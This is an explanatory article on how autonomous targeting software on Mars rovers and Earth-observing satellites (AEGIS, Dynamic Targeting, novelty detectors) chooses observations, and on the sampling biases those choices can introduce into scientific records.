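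According to JPL's current account, ChemCam's average rate rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after Curiosity began using AEGIS. JPL calls this a 25 per cent increase, but it works out at 22 per cent. In a 2017 news report on the 2017 paper, reproduced by The Verge Today, the rise was from 256 to 327, or 28 per cent. JPL attributes its figures to a 2023 publication by Verma, so the two pairs probably cover different periods, and the later pair should be the better guide to AEGIS's lasting effect.

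A before-and-after comparison alone can't show that AEGIS caused the increase, because other things about the mission may also have changed. But the increase is about the size AEGIS would be expected to produce. SuperCam typically fires about 300 times at each AEGIS target. If ChemCam fires a similar number, 56 extra shots per sol would be one extra target every five or six sols, about as often as Curiosity's team used AEGIS in the first year.

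Some of the extra targets stood out for their composition. On sol 1612 of Curiosity's mission, AEGIS chose the target with the highest chlorine concentration that ChemCam had ever measured. On sol 1662 it chose one with unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron. The science team followed up both discoveries. On sol 910 of Perseverance's mission, AEGIS chose the target where SuperCam first detected silica-enriched material at Jezero from an ancient hydrothermal system, in which hot water moved through the rock.

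AEGIS chose the chlorine and silica targets by their appearance. It hadn't been set to look for either substance and couldn't have detected them in a navigation image, so the chemistry came as a surprise. The finds therefore support making more measurements in new places, but only weakly support the particular profile AEGIS used. A blind shot at the same stops might have hit the same material or soil. The finds are also a few highlights from nearly 900 targets, and JPL doesn't say how often human-chosen targets produced something equally striking.

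AEGIS also improves measurements of targets that people have chosen. The mineral veins on Curiosity's route are often less than 5 millimetres wide, and JPL puts the typical pointing uncertainty at about 2 milliradians, or a centimetre at five metres. AEGIS can take a close-up picture, find the vein and correct the aim before the laser fires. Francis and Estlin report that this improved the pointing in every run up to March 2018. Without the correction, ChemCam could hit the surrounding rock instead, and veins would be harder to measure because they are thin.

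### How AEGIS results change human choices

ChemCam's results from an AEGIS target sometimes reach Earth in time for the next day's planning. Francis and Estlin describe two common ways the team uses them. If the chemistry looks interesting, the team often selects related targets for a closer look. If three types of rock are within reach and AEGIS has already measured one, the team may concentrate on the other two.

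Following up on AEGIS's finds and filling the gaps it left are both good uses of the rover's time, but the first adds more of what AEGIS found to the human-chosen record, while the second adds more of what it left out. A later researcher who compared the human and AEGIS targets without knowing why people had chosen theirs could misread the difference. The 56 targets people chose on the Perseverance drive aren't an independent check on AEGIS's 56, because people may have chosen some of them based on what AEGIS had already measured.

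Autonomous targeting can influence decisions about a whole site. In one case, according to JPL, SuperCam data from AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the Perseverance team was looking for, so the team drove on without collecting a sample. This saved the mission a lot of effort if the measured rocks represented the site well. But the decision depended on a few rocks that the profile had ranked highly. If a darker rock nearby had the right chemistry, the mission lost an opportunity and would probably never find out, though JPL gives no reason to think this happened.

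Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into Mars Science Laboratory rover mission operations* how Curiosity's team has adapted its procedures and exploration strategy to autonomous targeting. They note that having so many more measurements has benefited studies of how much materials vary and of changes along the rover's route. More closely spaced measurements help in detecting changes along the route, but they are less reliable for estimating how varied the ground is, because AEGIS keeps choosing the same general kind of rock.

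The 2024 paper calls data from AEGIS-selected and human-selected targets "directly comparable". This is true of the measurements themselves, since SuperCam takes both in the same way. But two accurate sets of measurements can still differ because AEGIS and people select rocks by different rules. A spectrum alone doesn't show whether AEGIS or a person selected the target, so researchers also need to know how each one was chosen.

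### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

Measuring AEGIS's bias would require comparing the chemistry of its targets with that of targets chosen another way. The published rates compare targets by type of material, such as outcrop or soil. No study appears to have compared the composition of AEGIS, human-chosen and blind targets while accounting for the rover's location.

Blind targets are the most promising comparison group. Before AEGIS, Curiosity's team sometimes took blind shots with ChemCam after a drive, and Francis and colleagues cite a 2014 abstract by Cousin and colleagues as evidence that this was productive. Francis told JPL in 2017 that about half of the shots hit soil. Those shots don't help a team looking for bedrock, but they are useful for estimating what covers the ground. The chance that a blind shot hits a given material depends largely on how much of the ground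 the material covers, and not on how bright it looks.

Blind shots aren't a perfect random sample of Mars, because rovers go where people send them and stop where the ground is safe. AEGIS targets measured after similar drives have the same limitation. The harder problem is that Curiosity's blind shots mostly come from earlier in the mission, when the rover was on different ground. Any difference in chemistry between the two groups could therefore come from AEGIS or from the location. Separating these causes would require both kinds of measurement at the same stops.

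Such a test would need many blind shots. If fewer than one in five hits the preferred material, collecting 50 blind measurements of it would take more than 250 shots at different places. AEGIS would need fewer than 60 attempts to do the same at the success rate it achieved over the longer period. A mission could spread the blind shots over several years by reserving a small share of its post-drive measurements for them, but each would replace a measurement that the scientists would probably have preferred.

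A comparison with human targeting needs different safeguards. Wang and colleagues set the condition that images and decision time be equal. To meet it, a geologist might get the same navigation picture as AEGIS, the same request for pale bedrock and no more than seven or eight minutes to choose. The geologist would also have to choose before seeing AEGIS's choice or any chemical results. On a normal planning day, the team on Earth has longer to decide and may also have colour pictures from other cameras.

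This exercise would show whether a person and AEGIS pick the same rocks from the same picture. To learn whether their picks differ in chemistry, the team would need the rover to measure both rocks before leaving. Even if the two agreed perfectly, both might favour pale bedrock, so the blind shots would still be needed to find what both had left out.

An easier first step would be to rerun AEGIS on archived pictures from hundreds of stops and compare the brightness, size and shape of the chosen and rejected rocks. In 2017 JPL published examples of such output, with different colors for rejected candidates, retained candidates, the top choice and the runner-up. For adaptive rover surveys in general, Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report which observations the system rejected and whether its choices changed the mix of samples. The AEGIS pictures could show how strongly the profile selects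 by appearance, but only measurements of the rejected rocks could show how much that selection changes the chemical record.

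## What do Earth-observing satellites miss when they choose their own scenes?

A satellite in low orbit has about a minute to decide whether to photograph a storm or a fire ahead, which is less time than AEGIS has. Much of what the software rejects is no loss, because an ordinary camera can't see the ground through cloud. But the selection leads to errors if someone later treats the clear scenes as typical of all weather, or the recorded storms as typical of all storms.

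### Ninety seconds from first look to picture

Dynamic Targeting is JPL's method for making this decision in orbit. Its forerunner was an experiment on the EO-1 satellite, which for over a decade analysed its own images and scheduled new ones within about one orbit, or 90 minutes (Breitfeld, Candela and colleagues, 2025, *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites*). Dynamic Targeting has to finish before the satellite flies over the scene.

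The cloud-avoiding software first flew in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) explains that the satellite has only one camera, so it tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. A neural network then marks the cloudy pixels. The software averages the cloud along the direction of flight to get one value for each position from left to right, picks the strip with the least cloud, and converts its position into a roll angle for the satellite. Meanwhile, the satellite tilts back to look down, and it takes the picture as it passes over the strip.

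All this takes 60 to 90 seconds, with only about six available for analysing the image. Near the equator, the Earth's rotation can carry a scene 42 kilometres sideways in 90 seconds, so engineers calculate a correction before the flight.

The software can also cancel the picture if the whole scene is cloudy, which leaves storage for another target. This could save a lot of storage, because clouds block the view of optical instruments as much as two-thirds of the time, according to NASA JPL. The team had run eight flight tests by the end of August 2025, enough to show that the steps fit into the time available but too few to show how often the software mistakes clear ground for cloud.

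Japan's GOSAT-2, which measures greenhouse gases, already uses a related method routinely. As *Greenhouse gases Observing SATellite 2 (GOSAT-2)* describes, the instrument turns to its next scheduled point and a small camera photographs the area around it. Software finds a gap in the clouds, the instrument shifts to it, and the next measurement starts 650 milliseconds after the last one ended. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that this increased the number of clear-sky observations by a factor of 1.8.

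### How much is a scene worth?

Avoiding clouds is a simple goal, but if some clear scenes matter more than others, the planner needs a utility for each one, as the OWLS software did for its recordings. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested several utility formulas in simulation, using real cloud and rainfall data. Each simulated pass lasted 30 to 35 minutes and allowed 100 images, enough to fill about a fifth of the available four-second slots. The planner tried to maximize the total utility of those images.

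For plain cloud avoidance, a clear scene is worth 10 and a cloudy one 1. To favour populated places, the researchers made the value of a clear scene depend on p, the number of people per square kilometre:

utility = 10^(p/10,000 + 1)

Clear uninhabited land is still worth 10, but a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre is worth 100. For storm hunting, the value depends on the rainfall rate r as a fraction of the highest rate in the data:

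utility = 100^(r/r_max)

A dry scene is then worth 1, a storm at half the maximum rate 10, and the heaviest storm 100. In a fourth scenario, the researchers placed 20 squares, each 20 to 100 kilometres wide, at random along the satellite's path and assigned a value of 100 to clear views inside them.

The table gives the average and highest utility of the scenes in each scenario. The last three columns show the utility collected by each method of choosing images, as a percentage of an upper limit that ignores the time needed to turn the sensor.

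| Goal | Average utility | Highest utility | Looking straight down | Best planner with onboard lookahead | Planner with weather-satellite data too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid cloud | 4.24 | 10 | 41.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Clear views of populated places | 4.26 | 1,477 | 9.6% | 52.0% | 72.8% |
| Clear views of random squares | 4.90 | 100 | 4.8% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Storms | 1.02 | 100 | 24.4% | 47.5% | 67.2% |

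Adding population to the formula raises the average value only from 4.24 to 4.26, because very dense places are rare. But the highest value rises from 10 to 1,477, for a place with nearly 22,000 people per square kilometre. One clear image of that place is worth more than all 100 of the satellite's images would be if they showed clear, uninhabited land.

The best way to use the satellite's images therefore depends on a few such scenes. An onboard lookahead gives about a minute's warning, so the planner may have used up its images before a city or a storm comes into view. Weather satellites in geostationary orbit can show conditions along the whole path, up to 35 minutes ahead. The planner divides the pass into 40-second stretches and uses this data to give each a share of the images in proportion to its expected utility. This collected about 40 per cent more utility for populated places and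 storms, but made little difference in the other two scenarios, where good targets were common enough that the planner didn't need the longer warning.

The constants in the formulas can also affect the schedule. If the researchers had used 10 instead of 100 in the storm formula, every pair of storms would have stayed in the same order, but the heaviest storm would have counted as much as about three half-strength storms instead of ten. A planner that adds up utilities could then have produced a different schedule. Kangaslahti and colleagues used powers of ten throughout for consistency, which is reasonable for comparing planners, but a science mission would need a better reason for treating one extreme storm as equal to ten moderate ones.

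None of these percentages measures how well the images represent the Earth. Looking straight down at regular intervals scores lowest in every row, but it probably gives the fairest sample of what lies beneath the satellite. Its 41.9 per cent in the cloud-avoidance row is about 4.2 per image if the maximum is 10, almost exactly the average for all scenes. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe this method as typical of current Earth science missions. A mission that replaced it would collect far more of the images its operators wanted, but researchers would lose a sample they could average without knowing much about how the satellite had chosen it.

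### What a cancelled picture would have shown

A visible-light camera cannot photograph the ground through solid cloud, so a land scientist loses nothing if the satellite cancels the picture. The record loses a picture of the cloud, but a short log entry giving the time, place and cloud fraction would preserve much of what a climatologist might want from it.

Cancelling a clear scene by mistake loses a usable image. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared the cloud map from a geostationary satellite with one from MODIS, an instrument on a lower-orbiting satellite. The two agreed on only about 80 per cent of pixels, and when they differed, the geostationary map showed cloud and MODIS clear sky more often than the reverse. CogniSAT-6 uses its own cloud detector, so that error rate doesn't apply to it. But if a detector wrongly reports cloud mostly over one kind of surface, the images will underrepresent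 that surface.

Satellites that measure surface temperature in the infrared can't do so through cloud, so even with a perfect cloud detector, an average of their readings covers only clear weather. During the day, the ground is usually cooler under cloud than under a clear sky. The resulting *clear-sky bias* is the average for clear conditions minus the average for all conditions.

Gallo and Krishnan (2022), in *Evaluation of the Bias in the Use of Clear-Sky Compared with All-Sky*, measured the bias with infrared thermometers near the ground, which work in any weather. They took five years of daytime readings at two stations, in Rhode Island and Montana, and used MODIS cloud data to identify the days when a satellite could have measured the temperature. The 44.1 per cent of readings that qualified were on average 2.58°C warmer than the full set, so the cloudy readings must have averaged roughly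 4.6°C cooler than the clear ones.

The bias varied a lot with season and place. It averaged 5.6°C in May and −0.1°C in January, when cloud helps keep the ground warm. The yearly bias averaged 3.6°C in Montana and 1.6°C in Rhode Island, so subtracting the same correction from every satellite reading would not work.

Microwaves pass through most clouds, so they can be used to estimate the bias for the whole planet. Ermida, Trigo and colleagues used three years of microwave data in *Quantifying the Clear‐Sky Bias of Satellite Land Surface Temperature Using Microwave‐Based Estimates* (2019) and found that clear-sky averages at middle latitudes were generally 2 to 8 degrees too warm by day. At night they were about 2 degrees too cool, because the ground loses heat faster under a clear sky. In arid regions, where few days are cloudy, the bias was very small.

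Not every study has found a bias of this size. Gallo and Krishnan cite a study by Chen and colleagues that compared monthly satellite averages with ground readings at 156 sites and found no significant bias. However, the satellite and ground instruments were different, and a satellite pixel was several kilometres wide while a ground thermometer viewed a single spot. These differences could have hidden a bias. Gallo and Krishnan used the same thermometers for both averages, so their result is more convincing for the two sites they studied, but two sites are too few to represent a continent.

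Clear-sky records can also miss the hottest days. In Rhode Island in March 2019, the clear late-morning readings averaged 7.28°C, almost the same as the 7.26°C average for all late-morning readings. But the highest clear reading was 15.5°C, while the true maximum was 25.2°C, on a day that MODIS had marked as cloudy. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) describes a similar problem in cities, where clouds often leave gaps in the data during extreme heat.

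Cloud biases infrared records toward clear skies whether or not the satellite chooses its own scenes. An infrared satellite with Dynamic Targeting would collect more clear readings, which would make the clear-sky average more precise but no closer to the all-weather average.

However, choosing scenes on board can add its own bias by changing where the images come from. If the satellite skips a cloudy rainforest and photographs a desert instead, deserts take up more of the collection, and an average that counts every image equally shifts towards them. Researchers can largely avoid this by averaging within each region before combining the regions, as long as every region has some images. The bias is harder to correct when the satellite keeps choosing one place over another nearby, such as a clear valley over the cloudy ridge beside it.

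### Too many severe storms

Storm hunting creates a different distortion, because the satellite could have measured the storms it skips. Suppose a region has 90 moderate storms, each with 10 millimetres of rain, and ten severe ones, each with 50 millimetres. The true average is 14 millimetres. If a satellite measures all ten severe storms and ten of the moderate ones, the average in its data is 30 millimetres, more than twice the true figure. The sample would still suit a study of how severe storms work.

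The lookahead data show, at least roughly, the storms that the satellite chose not to measure. A mission that kept these data could see how far its sample had shifted, and perhaps correct for the shift by weighting.

Statisticians have a measure for this kind of shift, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which gives a single number for how much one distribution differs from another. Esmaeili and Grogan (2025), in *Evaluating Earth-Observing Satellite Sampling Effectiveness Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, used it to test how fairly different satellite orbits would sample storms. Let g(x) be the distribution of rainfall among all storms, and f(x) the distribution among the storms a satellite sees. Then:

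D(f‖g) = ∫ f(x) log[f(x)/g(x)] dx

For each amount of rain, the formula divides the frequency of such storms in the satellite's sample by their true frequency. It then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the sample. The result is zero if the two distributions match, and it is larger the more they differ.

Esmaeili and Grogan simulated 20 arrangements of one or two satellites passing over the south-western United States during two months of the summer monsoon. The storms also came from a simulation, so the researchers knew about every one. The best arrangement, two satellites in orbits timed for 8 p.m., had a divergence of 0.0404. The worst, a single satellite timed for midnight, had a divergence of 0.2332 and missed much of the afternoon and early-evening activity. Timing seems to have mattered more than the number of satellites, since one satellite at 8 p.m. had a divergence of 0.0772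 and two at midnight had a divergence of 0.1643.

The satellites in this study record every storm that comes into view, so the study evaluates orbits rather than onboard choice. The same calculation would work for a storm-hunting planner, with f as the storms it measured and g as all the storms in its lookahead data. Kangaslahti and colleagues report only the total utility their planners collected, which can't show how far the sample shifted.

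The formula could mislead anyone who does try this because, in this direction, it penalises a sample far more for containing too much of something rare than for leaving it out. In the example of 100 storms, the satellite whose sample is half severe storms has a divergence of 0.51. A satellite that saw only moderate storms would score just 0.11, even though it had missed every severe storm in the region. Swapping f and g reverses this, and the score for leaving out a whole class of storm becomes infinite. Esmaeili and Grogan also cut off their calculation at the 99th percentile of rainfall to limit the influence of outliers. That suits a comparison of orbits, but it excludes the top 1 per cent, which contains the storms a hunting satellite would be looking for.

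### The ozone readings that NASA is supposed to have deleted

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two of the NASA scientists involved, reports that NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings and that the team investigated them almost a year before British scientists announced the hole in a paper in May 1985. People often tell a different version as a warning about automatic filters, in which the software threw out the readings as errors and NASA found them only after the British announcement.

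The instruments, aboard the Nimbus-7 satellite, measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere. To turn that light into an amount of ozone, the software had to assume how ozone varies with height. It selected from 21 standard profiles based on earlier measurements, with totals between 200 and 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them as suspect. In the data for September and October 1983, it rejected many readings over Antarctica this way.

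Data processing was about nine months behind, so the team didn't see these results until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say people found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the ageing satellite but soon ruled that out. They then checked its readings against a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported values about twice as high. RealClimate (2017) gives the station's figure as around 300 Dobson units and adds that the satellite's readings elsewhere were normal, which made the disagreement more puzzling.

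The South Pole figures were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and the station's scientists later retracted them. Britain's Halley Bay station had correct readings, but it didn't send them to the archive NASA used. In October 1983, one of the British scientists wrote to another NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units. There is no record that the question reached the ozone team, which in any case hadn't yet processed the data. New measurements from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its results to a conference.

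Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and RealClimate relies partly on their statements, so these accounts aren't independent. But the conference summary supports them, because the team submitted it five months before the British paper came out. The popular story is right that the software couldn't turn the most important readings into usable ozone values, because nobody had given it a profile for air with so little ozone. The team got round this by extending the lowest profiles downwards, which it could do only because the original measurements still existed.

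The large number of flags was itself a clue that something had changed. An onboard filter could give a similar clue if it recorded how many scenes it rejected in each region and why. But if a filter had cancelled the observations, as CogniSAT-6 does with cloudy scenes, the team would have had nothing to reprocess when the South Pole station's readings turned out to be wrong.

### Demonstrations and routine use in 2026

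*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes how satellites have begun to move from simple filters, such as the one on Phi-Sat-1 that discarded cloudy images, to more general vision-language models. These models take an image and a written instruction and produce a written answer.

YAM-9, a Loft Orbital satellite, carries such a model as part of a JPL program called NAVI-Orbital. Operators can ask it in ordinary language to find bridges or signs of flooding. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports that, in a test on the ground, the system put 88.2 per cent of 7,960 images into the right category, such as beach, farmland or mountains. By 1 July 2026, the satellite had made only two live captures in orbit.

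About 940 images in the test also ended up in the wrong category. If the satellite used these labels to decide which images to keep, scientists would need to know which categories the mistakes fell into, because an overall accuracy of 88 per cent could hide much lower accuracy for one kind of landscape.

Satellites have also begun to schedule their own observations, though mainly for surveillance. In November, SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) covered a demonstration by Ubotica, which supplied CogniSAT-6's processor. The company is selling governments and maritime agencies a service that detects threats at sea, according to Evertiq's *Ubotica raises $11M to scale real-time maritime intelligence* (2026). Another project, with Synspective and Phantom Space, was at the letter-of-intent stage by early December, according to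 Faleti's *Synspective, Ubotica and Phantom Space Plan Orbital AI Demonstration for SAR Intelligence* (2026).

Among these systems, only EO-1 and GOSAT-2 have a long record of choosing observations for science. GOSAT-2's rule is also narrow enough to describe in a sentence. NAVI-Orbital uses a written prompt, which is much easier to change. Its developers say that giving the satellite a new target used to require revalidating the onboard software and now requires editing and uploading some text. This should let more scientists use the satellite, but the selection rule could change from one week to the next. A later researcher would need the exact prompt and model version in use that day to work out why a scene is missing from the archive.

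## Does novelty detection find what scientists would call interesting?

Novelty detectors find things scientists would call interesting more often than chance would, but not reliably. They appeal to mission teams because, unlike AEGIS and the storm-hunting planners, they don't require anyone to describe the target in advance. In a 2020 test on pictures from Curiosity, they chose rocks that an expert had marked as novel about twice as often as random choice did. But different detectors picked different rocks from the same picture, and some picks looked strange only because of the camera or the software.

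The best anecdote in favour of novelty detection comes from a field test near Flagstaff, Arizona, in August 2002. Geologists directed a test rover called FIDO remotely, as they would on a Mars mission, and failed to identify a piece of petrified wood in one of its pictures. Castaño and colleagues ran novelty software on 25 images from the test, which contained 178 rocks. The version they used learns a boundary around the feature vectors of earlier rocks and scores a new rock by how far outside the boundary it falls.

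The software ranked the image with the petrified wood sixth. A rover able to send six images would have sent it, whereas six images chosen at random would have included it only 24 per cent of the time. Team members who had studied the pictures and visited the site considered the wood one of the most important rocks in the set. This is only one case, and a rover able to send only five images would have left it out. Still, the software had no information about petrified wood and picked out something that trained people had overlooked.

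### Three ways to measure how unusual a rock is

In the seven-rock example, novelty was the distance from the nearest group centre. Later work on Mars images mostly uses three other kinds of detector, with different definitions of "unusual".

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which earlier rocks vary, then tries to rebuild each new rock using only those directions. If x is the new rock's feature vector, μ the average of the earlier ones, and U a matrix whose columns are the main directions, then:

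rebuilt x = μ + UUᵀ(x − μ)

novelty = ‖x − rebuilt x‖

The double bars mean length, so the score is the distance between the rock and its reconstruction. Suppose the earlier rocks averaged 5 for brightness and 5 for angularity, and each extra point of brightness came with one less point of angularity. A single direction captures that pattern. A new rock with a brightness of 9 and an angularity of 1 fits it perfectly and scores zero, even if no earlier rock was that bright. A rock with 7 for both breaks the pattern and scores 2.8.

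The Reed-Xiaoli detector, or RX, measures a rock's distance from the average of a background set, relative to how much the background varies in that direction:

novelty = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the earlier rocks had a standard deviation of 3 along the pattern and 0.5 across it, the rock with two 7s scores 32 and the very bright one scores 3.6. So RX assigns some novelty to an extreme example of a familiar pattern, which PCA can miss entirely. A variant called Local RX needs no record of earlier rocks, because it compares each pixel with a ring of pixels around it. It then averages the results over the target.

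An Isolation Forest measures how easily random cuts separate a rock from the rest. The software picks a feature at random, picks a random value between the lowest and highest, divides the rocks there, and repeats until each rock is alone. It does this many times, typically building 100 such "trees", and counts the cuts c that each tree needed to isolate the rock:

average cuts = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀) / 100

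The fewer cuts it takes to isolate a rock, the more novel it counts as. If five rocks have brightnesses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, a random cut between 1 and 10 isolates the brightest rock two times in three. The rock at 2 always needs at least two cuts, because it has neighbours on both sides.

JPL's DEMUD software scores items by reconstruction error, as PCA does, but it adds each item it selects to its model before choosing the next. Similar items then become easier to reconstruct and rank lower. *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019) compares DEMUD with a version that doesn't update its model, using images from Curiosity. On a measure of discovery over the first 300 selections, DEMUD scored 91.5 and the fixed version 39.5. DEMUD's first ten selections covered eight kinds of image.

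### Twelve rankings of the same rocks

*Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) tested these detectors on the job AEGIS does. It used 6,005 candidate targets that Rockster, the rock-outlining program in AEGIS, had found in Curiosity's navigation images between 2016 and 2019. Raymond Francis, a co-author and one of AEGIS's developers, marked 108 of them as novel. Those 108 came from 28 sols, and the detectors ranked all the candidates from each of those sols. Every detector except Local RX compared the candidates with targets from earlier sols.

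The researchers counted how many novel targets appeared in each detector's top two, because AEGIS usually has time for only one or two. That makes 56 choices, but the highest possible score was 54, since two of the sols must have had only one novel target. Random choice scored 14.5 on average, and AEGIS's own rankings scored 23. The detectors' scores depended on how the software described each target:

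| Description of the target | PCA | DEMUD | RX | Local RX | Isolation Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels (4,096 numbers) | 32 | 32 | – | 33 | 27 |
| Brightness statistics (7 numbers) | 25 | 29 | 21 | – | 23 |
| Brightness and shape (9 numbers) | 31 | 26 | 32 | – | 34 |

Isolation Forest had the highest score in the table, 34, but only 23 with brightness statistics, no better than AEGIS. It probably did poorly on raw pixels because a cut on one random pixel out of thousands gives little information about a rock. DEMUD did best on raw pixels and worst on brightness and shape, so no single description worked well for every detector.

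Wagstaff and colleagues report that all five detectors beat AEGIS, which is true if each uses its best description. A mission would have to choose the description without seeing these scores. The 12 combinations average about 29, still twice the random score, and ten of them beat AEGIS. The advantage over chance is fairly solid, but the order among the leaders depends on one or two rocks. A related test, *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection*, produced a different order, with Local RX first, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS, in its first three scenarios.

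The 2020 test was also easier than a real drive because it included only sols with something novel in view. The random score implies that about a quarter of the available choices were novel. The test therefore doesn't show how many laser measurements a detector would waste at stops with nothing new. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest letting a novel target replace AEGIS's top-ranked target only if its score passes a threshold. When there is time for two measurements, they suggest one target of each kind.

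*VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer detectors on small tiles cut from Curiosity's colour images, in which two experts had marked the novel geology. The best, PatchCore, gave a novel tile a higher score than a typical one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for an earlier method. But when only 5 per cent of the test tiles were novel, its precision, averaged over possible cutoffs, was 0.16, so roughly five of every six tiles it flagged were ordinary. PatchCore would still save a scientist time, because random flagging would have been wrong 19 times in 20. But a rover that fired its laser at every flagged tile would mostly hit familiar rock.

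### Choosing a detector means guessing what is out there

On sol 1683, Rockster outlined 11 targets, two of which were plate-like exposures of eroded layers that Francis had marked as novel. PCA and DEMUD chose one of them and Local RX chose the other. Isolation Forest, RX and AEGIS each chose a different target, and Francis had marked none of those three as novel.

Such disagreements were common. When they used brightness and shape to describe the rocks, DEMUD and Isolation Forest agreed on only 23 of their 56 choices. But when PCA and DEMUD used raw pixels, they agreed on 55 of 56, even though DEMUD's updating had made a large difference in the 2019 comparison. This is probably because adding one more rock hardly changes a model built from a long record, so updating matters much more in a list of 300 than in the top two choices.

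Some of the disagreement arises because detectors respond to different kinds of novelty. In *Comparison of Novelty Detection Methods for Multispectral Images from the Mastcam Instrument* (2020), Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues tested four methods on images that Curiosity's mast camera had taken through six colour filters, and concluded that the best method depends on the type of novelty sought. A method closely related to PCA did best on meteorites, bedrock, broken rocks and loose rocks. A generative adversarial network, which trains one neural network to imitate typical images and another to spot the imitations, did best on drill holes, brushed spots and piles of dumped sample.

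Scientists using novelty detection don't have to describe the rock they hope to find, but they still have to guess how it will be unusual when they choose a detector and a set of features, which takes away part of the method's appeal. Running two detectors that select different targets would make them less dependent on one guess. In the 2020 study, Local RX on raw pixels found nine targets that PCA and DEMUD had missed, including three with veins and four with layering.

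### What one expert's labels can establish

Francis marked targets that Curiosity's science team might have considered novel or interesting and that had not appeared in earlier navigation images. His labels are good evidence that the detectors' choices overlap with what a well-informed team member would want. The study used no second labeller, so the labels don't show whether a colleague would have marked the same rocks. They also don't show whether the rocks had unusual chemistry.

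The labels also combine novelty with other reasons for wanting a measurement. On sol 1685, Francis marked two targets with plate-like layers. Several detectors also chose a third target with the same layers, and this choice counted as a mistake because he had not marked it. The third target was farther away and partly covered by sand, so the laser would probably have hit sand. Wagstaff and colleagues accept it as a valid choice for novelty but a poor one for measurement. The detectors had no information about whether the laser could get a useful reading.

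AEGIS's score of 23 supports the same conclusion. It doesn't look for novelty, yet it found over 50% more than random choice did. The team often sets AEGIS to look for pale rock, and the things Francis marked included pale veins and pale bedrock.

The most serious limit of testing a detector against an expert's labels is that anything the expert missed counts as a false alarm. If one of the remote geologists in the FIDO test had labelled the images, this would probably have happened with the petrified wood. An expert's labels can show that software would save people time. To find out whether it also detects what people overlook, someone has to go back and examine the rocks on which the software and the expert disagree, but on Mars the rover has usually left by then.

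### Unusual for the wrong reason

The simplest false discoveries come from errors in outlining the rocks. On sol 1400, Francis had marked one target, a notably pale piece of bedrock. Outlines in which Rockster had apparently merged a few rocks into one also ranked high on several lists. The merged shapes had uncommon feature values, but the rocks themselves may have been ordinary.

Novelty detectors can also flag artefacts of the camera and its image compression. In the multispectral test by Kerner and colleagues, 22 of RX's 200 highest-ranked images contained novel geology. A random selection of 200 would have contained about 31, because 237 of the 1,539 test images were novel. The false alarms suggested that RX was responding to sudden colour changes caused by JPEG compression.

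A score for a whole target or picture can hide small features. A thin vein, for example, has little effect on a target's score because it changes only a small share of the 4,096 values. When all the methods used raw pixels, only Local RX found a target with a small bright vein on sol 1475.

Horton, Kerner and colleagues (2021) met the same difficulty in *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis*, when they built novelty maps for the team that plans Curiosity's observations. They first ranked images by the average novelty of their pixels. Suppose a vein fills 1 per cent of an image and its pixels score 100, while the rest score 6. The average is 6.9, so a dull image whose pixels all score 8 would rank higher. Horton and colleagues switched to the highest pixel score, which puts the vein first. But one badly compressed pixel could now put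 an image at the top.

Their maps also picked out a faint ring around a rock that was nearly invisible in the ordinary colour picture. Members of the science team suspect the ring was a thin layer of bright dust rather than part of the rock. The map drew attention to a real difference, but scientists still had to work out what it meant.

DEMUD's results from Curiosity's laser needed the same kind of checking. In *Unusual ChemCam Targets Discovered Automatically in Curiosity's First Ninety Sols*, Wagstaff, Lanza and Wiens used it to search 11,750 spectra and name the element behind each surprise. The software attributed a peak in its tenth selection to barium. Later work found that the peak was probably titanium. The spectrum did deserve a closer look, but a rover acting alone on the barium label might have looked for the wrong element.

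The drill holes, brushed spots and dumped samples in the Mastcam test images are novel only in a narrow sense, because the rover made them. Horton and colleagues point out that operators already know about a pile the rover has just made. A detector could raise its average score by finding such items without being any better at finding unfamiliar geology.

### The meteorites that never became candidates

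Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues followed up the 2020 study with *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, which tested the detectors on two scenes that Curiosity had photographed both in grey with its navigation camera and in colour with its mast camera. One scene contained two large, dark meteorites, Lebanon and Littleton. Rockster missed both in the grey image, so no detector could choose them. In the colour image, every method's top choice was on a meteorite.

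Colour made much less difference in the other scene, a set of prominent veins at Garden City. Rockster found similar targets in both pictures, and every method except Isolation Forest selected the veins. Colour therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving Rockster enough contrast to find the meteorites, which even people have trouble seeing in the grey picture. The researchers say they need more scenes in which Rockster finds the feature in both pictures before they can tell whether colour also improves the ranking.

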